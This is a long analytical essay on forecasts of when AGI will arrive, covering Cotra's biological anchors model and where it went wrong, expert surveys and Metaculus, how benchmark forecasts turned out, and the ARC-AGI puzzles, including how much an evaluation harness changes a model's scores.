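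At Cotra's estimate of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and five years of better algorithms make that compute about four times as effective. The medium-horizon anchor still requires about 20 million times as much. Under these assumptions, higher spending, lower prices and better algorithms together multiply a developer's effective compute by about 2.5 each year, so it reaches the requirement around 2044.

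Repeating the calculation for every possible requirement, weighted by its probability, gives a distribution over dates. Cotra's distribution gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model overestimated the probability of early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation might cause delays, and underestimated the probability of later ones, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

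On his blog Cold Takes, her colleague Holden Karnofsky highlighted two conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions. Within a decade or so, AI models would be comparable in size to the human brain for the first time. If the trends continued, developers could probably afford the computing power for even the most demanding anchors within the century.

### What moved Cotra and Barnett in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The odds roughly tripled, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3 for two years of evidence and reflection. She has since moved her dates earlier again.

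Only some of the 2022 change came from language models. Cotra's top-ranked reason was that she now required less of a transformative model. She had previously thought it would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. Now she thought automating most of the work of developing AI would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. She expected coding models to automate AI development, but the argument doesn't depend on any result from an LLM.

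Cotra also moved her dates earlier because she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. In 2020, she had thought they would, and that training a model to do so would take a great deal of computation. By 2022 she still hadn't seen LLMs learn this efficiently. She argued that a model that translates after two examples has already learned both languages and only has to infer what the user wants. But she now thought that coding models could speed up AI research even if they learned inefficiently and worked close to their training data, and that more efficient learners would come later. She agreed with much of Benson-Tilsen's description of LLMs but still expected transformative AI sooner, on much the same grounds that Demski later gave.

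Her third reason did come from LLMs. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with comparatively little further training. Its horizon is about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor, so by her method it needs about a thirtieth of the computation.

Cotra gave less weight to the continued scaling of deep learning and to models' improving on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted. She had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling would work, so two more years of success were mostly what she expected. She also corrected an error unrelated to what LLMs could do. Her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low.

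Some evidence about LLMs pushed Cotra toward a later forecast. Months before ChatGPT's release, she was surprised that companies weren't doing more to sell products built on LLMs. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also found that developers were training overly large models on too little text. They concluded that, to get the best results from a given amount of computation, data should grow in proportion to the number of weights. Cotra had assumed that data would grow more slowly, in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 0.8.

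Cotra had set the size of her network by comparing it with the brain, so she took this discovery to mean that a network of that size would need more data, which would put AGI further away. The discovery also reduced the computing power needed for good performance, which could be a reason to expect AGI sooner. A reader objected that the old training method still worked, so finding a better one couldn't put the goal further away. That is right if the goal is a level of performance. Cotra's reading makes sense only if the brain's size is a better guide to what AGI requires, and that was the assumption most in doubt.

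Matthew Barnett offered bets against short timelines in April 2022 but had changed his mind by the end of the year. His first reason, given in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett 2022), was that language models were closer to human-level reasoning than he had believed. He had thought long chains of inference would be a special barrier, because one mistake can ruin everything after it. ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that the problem was about as hard as summarising a document. He didn't think GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had major new abilities. He had used earlier versions without finding prompts that brought out their abilities, so he was mostly correcting his own ignorance.

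Barnett had also built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He now thought large companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion sooner than he had assumed. He also gave some weight to almost everyone else moving their dates earlier, even after discounting for a bandwagon effect. But their shift is separate evidence only if they had seen something he hadn't.

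His own median date for world output growing by more than 30% a year was still 2047, with 2035 the most likely year. The forecast allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were "fundamentally wrong". Without those, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

### Where the anchors model went wrong

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra's original forecast was too late mostly because she assumed that better algorithms made computation about 30% more productive each year. Epoch AI's later estimate is about 200%, a threefold improvement. By the blog's account, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, both expected "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.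 Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 imply a factor of only about 2.5, so the gap is larger for that period.

In the medium-horizon example, changing only algorithmic progress, to threefold a year from 2020 onwards, moves the date from about 2044 to about 2032.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She took it largely from one study, which measured how much less computation newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Her caution was sensible, and it accounts for less than a third of the error, since even a halving every 16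 months is an improvement of only 68% a year. Later research found that the apparent pace differs about tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

The anchors drew much of the criticism but mattered less. The highest and lowest offset each other, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He was right, although he mostly meant the falling price of hardware and mentioned algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for important quantities where she needed distributions. As a result, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current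 median.

In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes the close match with current opinion as encouraging. The new figures show that developers are approaching Cotra's estimate of the computation AGI requires faster than she expected, but AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has tested the estimate itself. Many people who now expect AGI around 2030 rely on the same trends, so their agreement adds little evidence.

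The AI Futures Project still estimates how much effective compute its Automated Coder milestone would take, but it bases this estimate on the length of coding tasks that models can complete. Forecasters can check this measure against new models every few months, which they could never do with comparisons to nematodes.

### The argument from inputs

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Cotra thanks for several of her 2022 reasons, makes an argument that doesn't depend on a precise estimate of how much computation AGI requires. In an interview that Benson-Tilsen quotes in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Shulman says developers have been scaling up computation four times as fast as for most of AI's history. He argues that they are therefore moving through the range of possible requirements much faster than before, which makes the chance of reaching AGI in any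 given year unusually high.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will take between one and 10^12 times as much computation as the largest training run so far, with each of those 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) equally likely. If computation grows fivefold a year, developers cover 0.7 of an order each year, which gives about a 6% chance of reaching AGI in the first year. If computation doubles only every two years, they cover 0.15 of an order a year and the chance is about 1%. With fast growth, the yearly chance rises the longer AGI fails to appear, because fewer possibilities remain, and would be about 8% after five years without success.

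LLMs matter to this argument only because they persuaded companies to pay for faster growth.

Benson-Tilsen would accept the argument if developers were scaling up every input AGI needs, but he thinks they aren't scaling up original thinking about intelligence. There are many more AI researchers than before, but their work is correlated, and many of them are enlarging, applying or varying existing ideas. Someone who gives his view even odds, and thinks the yearly chance would be about half a percent if he is right, would lower the 6% to about 3%, which is still far above his own estimates.

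Shulman's fallback argument is that, with enough computation, people could run an enormous evolutionary process that finds general intelligence, which is also the idea behind Cotra's evolution anchor. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but doesn't expect this soon. Somebody would first have to design a world in which interesting things evolve, and he expects early attempts to produce almost nothing. Shortcuts that save computation might also cut off an important part of the search. Evolution also seems to need many steps in sequence, which limits how much running more computers in parallel can help.

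The history of deep learning gives each of them some support. As Epoch AI notes, researchers proposed many of the field's successful methods decades before they had enough computation to make them competitive. An apparent shortage of ideas can therefore be a shortage of computation. But somebody had to think of those methods first. If the ideas AGI needs are already in old papers, researchers should soon find out which ones they are as computation grows, but Benson-Tilsen's objection stands if nobody has had those ideas yet.

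### What language models did to the inputs

Revenue from LLMs now helps pay for the growth that Shulman describes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic making up more of the total, since its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, which Todd thinks it can't sustain because there isn't enough computing power available.

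Demand has also raised the price of computation, which had been falling by about 30% a year, roughly as Cotra assumed, but rose by 30% in the four months before Todd's article. Todd calculates that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If those workers became as useful as office staff, who cost about $50 an hour in the United States, the rent could go much higher.

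Higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but each dollar buys less computation. If spending doubles while prices rise by 30%, computation grows by only 54%. A forecaster who assumes that computation grows as fast as revenue or investment will therefore overestimate its growth when prices are rising.

The long-run fall in hardware prices has also helped people who aren't working on LLMs. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run as large as GPT-3's costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a small group with a different idea might be able to raise.

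François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, nevertheless thinks LLMs have delayed AGI. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he said that OpenAI had set progress back by perhaps five to ten years. In his view, excitement about LLMs drew people and money away from other approaches, and the leading companies stopped publishing their best research. A friend at one of the companies had told Patel in 2023 that he missed reading papers, because nothing worth reading came out any more.

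Chollet's claim depends on LLMs being a long way from AGI, because otherwise the researchers who switched to them were moving in the right direction. Benson-Tilsen also thinks LLMs are far from AGI, and similarly suspected that they had drawn attention away from other approaches. Even if they are right, the field has grown so much that more people could be working on alternatives now than before, despite being a small share of it. Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is a personal judgement, and nobody has measured how many promising projects LLMs displaced.

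### How long the growth can last

Spending can't multiply every year for long. Suppose the largest training run costs $5 billion and developers triple the budget each year. After four years, the largest run would cost $405 billion, which is more than 1% of American GDP. Cotra chose 1% as her ceiling after looking at past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Estimates of when growth in computing power must slow cluster around the end of the decade. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected growth in computation to start slowing in about four years. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning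 began as a tiny part of the cost of training, so developers could multiply it many times over without spending much, which they can't do again once it costs as much as pretraining.

Some limits have turned out to be less firm than they looked. In Patel's December 2023 debate, the sceptic warns that developers will start running out of good text within a year, and that reaching 10^35 FLOP would take about 100,000 times more data than they seem to have. The believer replies that once a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, developers can reward that success to make it more frequent. The sceptic answers that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can add abilities rather than bring out hidden ones.

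The reasoning models that began to appear nine months later supported the believer's case, at least on tasks that a program can score. Patel himself put a 70% chance on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware leading to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance on the sceptic being right that nothing much like an LLM will reach AGI.

Cotra's 2022 forecast, like Demski's, included a slowdown. Her probability of transformative AI was almost 4% a year just before 2040 and only 1% a year in the decade after. A reader objected, much as Benson-Tilsen did to Demski, that such a sudden fall would be justified only if she were very sure when the spending boom would end.

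If Shulman's argument is right, the expected date of AGI depends heavily on when growth in computing power slows. Suppose the probability for how much computation AGI requires is spread evenly over 12 orders of magnitude, and computing power grows fivefold a year from the end of 2026. If that growth never slows, the median date for AGI is 2035. If it falls to a doubling every two years at the end of 2030, the chance of AGI by then is 23%, and the median moves to 2052. Better algorithms could partly make up for the slower growth, but researchers need computation for the experiments that produce them.

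## How experts and forecasters changed their dates

When asked for a date, most AI researchers can only offer a judgement, not a forecast like Cotra's, whose assumptions anyone can check. Their judgements are still some evidence because they know the technology. A research group called AI Impacts has collected these judgements in much the same way since 2016.

### The survey before and after ChatGPT

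AI Impacts asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work. AI Impacts separately asks about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

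AI Impacts ran the 2022 round from June to August (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and finished about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers answered nearly the same questions in October 2023. The results below also include the first round, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the latest, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises the latest round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

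| Round | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between the first two survey rounds, researchers discovered scaling laws and OpenAI released GPT-3, yet the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier. Over the next 14 months, it moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 round recruited respondents from six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

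ChatGPT and its successors are the obvious explanation for the 13-year shift, but in the same months OpenAI also released GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI. ChatGPT may also have provided less new evidence than the size of the shift suggests. If many researchers had, like Barnett, overlooked what earlier models could do, much of the shift was a late response to evidence that already existed.

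Answers to narrower questions slightly support this reading. Both rounds asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average these dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for change. But someone who had studied what the new models could do would presumably have revised their dates for these tasks as well as their more distant, general forecast.

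Only 15% of the people invited replied to the survey in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the resulting bias is small, because the group pays respondents and its invitation doesn't mention risk. People who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and they expect high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others do, so this bias makes the survey's dates too late. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names.

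### Two questions with very different answers

In every round, researchers expected full automation of labour more than 50 years after high-level machine intelligence, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the first question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The second comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question is only about what is feasible.

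The answers also depend on the form of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain years. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, a bigger difference than ChatGPT had made. The survey gives the two forms equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that combining the answers into one curve also requires judgement calls about how to fit a distribution to each person's answers and how to average the results.

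These problems make the dates nearly useless as forecasts, but the changes between rounds are more reliable. In 2022, respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 38 years and full automation in 142. By the end of 2024, respondents expected them in 18 and 74 years, so both waits had roughly halved. This would fit people who have a fairly steady sense of how much closer the goal has come, but no reliable way to turn that into years. A forecaster can accept that researchers thought the remaining time had shrunk by about half without believing either 2042 or 2098.

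The answers also show that researchers were poor at predicting the order in which machines would learn to do things. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, where LLMs have since made some of their fastest progress.

### Doubting that scaling is enough

A survey in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, seems at first to contradict the move towards earlier dates. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, though The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* interpreted the result as being about language models. According to *Teun van der Weij's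 Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies.

The question wasn't about dates, and someone can doubt that scaling will be enough but still expect AGI soon. For example, Demski would agree with the 76%, but he gave AGI about a 30% chance by 2030 because he expected developers to keep finding new methods.

The two beliefs can change together. Suppose that in 2020 a researcher gave scaling a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2040, and gave new ideas a 20% chance if scaling failed, for a total of 24%. After seeing LLMs, she raises her estimate for scaling to 20%. She also raises her estimate for new ideas to 35%, because the field has far more money and AI can help with experiments. She still thinks scaling is unlikely to work, but her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 has doubled to 48%.

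An October 2026 poll suggests that some researchers do hold this combination of views. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. Just over 52% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. The poll is small and may not be representative, but if everyone answered both questions, some respondents must be in more than one of these groups, because the figures total more than 100%. If nobody who said AGI already existed also said it needed a breakthrough, at least 18% of respondents must expect both a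 breakthrough and AGI within five years.

Benson-Tilsen would agree with the AAAI majority that something is missing. He differs from the people in that 18% in how long he thinks it will take to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is a more useful comparison because it asks for dates and defines the system carefully. Its median expert put AGI at 2050 if it comes this century, and its superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047. Leaders of the main AI companies expect AGI far sooner, and Sarma and colleagues count some of them among the credible forecasters who gave one to four years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in the panel's earlier answers, most of which fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. The experts' median also hides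 a lot of variation in their forecasts, about half of it from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but experts and forecasters have also predicted AI test results a year or two ahead, and most of them underestimated the results.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores models would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, they expected 57.1% and models reached 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected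 on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand small changes designed to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Superforecasters and specialists made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. The institute later scored the questions that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given the eventual results on MATH and MMLU probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2%, while AI specialists had given them 21.4% and 25%. Both groups also gave low odds to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level that year. The specialists did better than the superforecasters, whose habit of expecting little change made their forecasts less accurate here.

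More recent forecasters knew all this and still underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with results, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In August 2025 he forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average expert's forecast, but models had scored 53% by the end of 2025. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

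According to Todd, the general public and the superforecasters were the least accurate, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. This is a good record, considering how much the leaders gain from enthusiasm about AI, but it covers only short-term predictions. Their dates for AGI remain untested.

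Todd blames two habits for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between that pace and the slower one before it. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be much closer to a high score than it looks.

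### Whether bad benchmark forecasts mean AGI is closer

Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to approach 100%, and they took about one. If the same correction applied to AGI, dividing the median expert's remaining 24 years by five would bring the expected date forward from 2050 to 2031.

A score can exceed a forecast for two reasons. The models may have improved faster than forecasters expected, in which case AGI is probably closer too. Or the test may have required less ability than they expected, in which case the score is little evidence that AGI is closer. Benson-Tilsen's missing update, that a success should also lower one's opinion of the test, applies to the second case.

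The size of the correction depends on how likely each explanation is. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to a fast world, in which AGI arrives by the mid-2030s, and 75% to a slow one, and then a model gets a surprisingly high test score. If that score had a 50% chance in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one, the fast world's probability rises to about 63%. But if tests often turn out to be easy, so that the score had a 30% chance in the slow world, the probability rises only to about 36%. Further surprises on similar tests add less than the first, because a forecaster who misjudged one set of mathematics problems has probably misjudged the next for the same reason.

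Forecasts about things other than tests help distinguish between the two explanations. Todd reports that most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Nobody designed these measures to be within reach of an LLM, so they are evidence that progress really was faster than expected. However, the forecasting error was far smaller for work tasks than for FrontierMath, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

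The errors justify moving AGI dates earlier, but by much less than dividing the expected wait by five would. People who think AGI mainly requires more progress in mathematics, programming and similar work have the most reason to move their dates, while those who think it depends on an ability these tests don't measure have less.

Unsolved mathematics is harder to dismiss as an easy test. Todd notes that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million reward, and only one had been solved at the time. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced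 an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. Mathematicians haven't yet validated it, which could take years, but if it holds, nearly everyone's forecast for one of the most demanding intellectual tasks was more than a decade too late.

### Why Metaculus moved later

Metaculus users can change their predictions whenever they like, so the site gives a more continuous record than a survey. Its best-known question asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. The median moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 by early 2026, while models were beating most forecasts on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. By late July 2026, the site listed a median of October 2032. For a question about a "weakly general" system, which has easier conditions, the median was August 2028.

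Part of the explanation is probably that the main question requires the same system to get through a long conversation with judges who are trying to catch it out, pass difficult tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Progress on mathematics doesn't help a system assemble the car, so a forecaster could correctly conclude that LLMs were improving faster than expected and still leave the date unchanged because robots weren't.

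A median moves later when progress is slower than forecasters expected, even if scores are rising quickly. OpenAI's first reasoning models had raised hopes by the end of 2024, but some people who followed AI closely found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025. Other forecasts also reversed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Given these reversals, forecasters shouldn't extrapolate from one year's movement on Metaculus.

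### When forecasters copy one another

Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. But these methods can influence one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Metaculus users can read Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, modellers can compare their results with Metaculus, and the researchers whom AI Impacts surveys can read about both in the news. Barnett, for example, took other people's shifts into account.

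Deferring to others is often sensible, but it can mislead people even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose each forecaster has private evidence that is right two times out of three, and they announce their views one after another. The first two both say that AGI is near. The third has evidence that it isn't, but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she also says it is near. Everyone after her faces the same choice. Economists call this an information cascade. A thousand people may agree, but an outsider who started with even odds should put the odds that they are right at only 4 to 1, because all the agreement rests on the first two people's evidence.

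Most copying among forecasters is only partial, but even partial copying greatly reduces the value of having many forecasters. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters.

The AI Impacts surveys are less open to this objection than a shift within the small community of people who write about AI timelines. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents' dates also varied widely, which wouldn't happen if everyone were copying the same figure. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their views differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. Many evidently didn't know what other researchers thought, so they couldn't have been deferring to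 them.

But people can also change their forecasts in the same direction because they saw the same evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably impressed most of the researchers who changed their dates between 2022 and 2023. Their reaction was informative for someone who had never tried either model, but someone who had already used the models and shortened their own timeline would be counting the same evidence twice if they shortened it again after reading the survey. The researchers' agreement makes it less likely that any one person misjudged what the models could do, but if impressive conversation is a poor guide to general intelligence, it may have misled all of them in the same way.

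## ARC-AGI puzzles and research mathematics as tests of novelty

If LLMs mostly recombine concepts they absorbed from human writing, as Benson-Tilsen believes, they should do badly on problems that need ideas the writing doesn't contain. ARC-AGI and research mathematics come close to testing this. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which book knowledge is almost useless. Research mathematics offers thousands of open problems, and models can't copy the solutions because nobody has found them yet.

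### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet set out the idea behind ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A chess program can beat every human player without being intelligent in any wider sense, because developers can make a program good at a single task by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one can handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks.

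A fair comparison between people and machines also has to allow for what each already knows. Chollet limited the knowledge his puzzles require to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves, or that a closed shape has an inside.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter in one way than definitions based on jobs, because a system that could do everyone's work but needed a million examples to learn each new task would meet those definitions but not this one. Such a system would also fit Benson-Tilsen's description of LLMs as inefficient learners.

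A puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, followed by a single grid whose partner the solver has to draw. In an invented example, the left-hand grid of the first pair contains a hollow red square and, some way off, one blue cell. In the right-hand grid, the square is filled with blue and the stray cell is gone. In the second pair, a hollow green rectangle fills with yellow and a stray yellow cell disappears. The third pair has two outlines, one with a gap, and only the closed one fills. The test grid contains a closed L-shaped outline, a broken ring and a stray grey cell. The solver should fill the L-shape with grey, leave the ring alone and remove the stray cell.

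Most people would find the rule quickly. They have to work out from three examples that the gap and the stray cell's colour matter and that the outlines' size, position and colour don't. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one doesn't help.

### Three versions of the test

In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on the first version, and the winner solved only about 20% of the hidden puzzles, by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. LLMs also did badly, even as developers scaled them up. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the newest ones still do badly if they have to answer without reasoning first.

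Scores rose when systems began to do more work on each puzzle. In 2024, contestants adjusted a model's weights using a puzzle's examples before it answered. The foundation lists 53.5% as the best score from this method, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports 55.5% for one team. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5%, according to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of $0.52 per puzzle.

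This history supports part of the sceptical argument. Pretraining didn't teach LLMs to handle unfamiliar puzzles, even though it improved them at nearly everything else. However, the missing ability was reasoning, and developers added it to the same kind of network less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

The foundation released a second version in March 2025, with puzzles that require applying several rules in sequence. People take about five minutes on average to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. The winner of that year's contest, which limited how much computing power entrants could use, scored 24%. Meanwhile, the leading companies' much larger models were improving fast.

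By then, the foundation suspected that the companies' training had undermined both versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is how ARC-AGI's files number the colours. The prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. Developers can prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. They can have the model invent and solve similar puzzles, use a program to check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these practice puzzles, few of the hidden ones would really be new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened, though it doesn't know whether anyone did it deliberately.

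The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can make a few kinds of move, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 others private. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

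A player's score depends on how many moves they need:

level score = (human moves / player's moves)²

A model's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human baseline moves to its own moves, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises a model that finds the answer by trying everything. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more.

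The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is still far above the 0.5% that the best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored on private games.

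### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on 55 of the private games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes its moves back.

OpenAI had already investigated the harness's effect in July, because its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and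 its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The results below give the score and total cost at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
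|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

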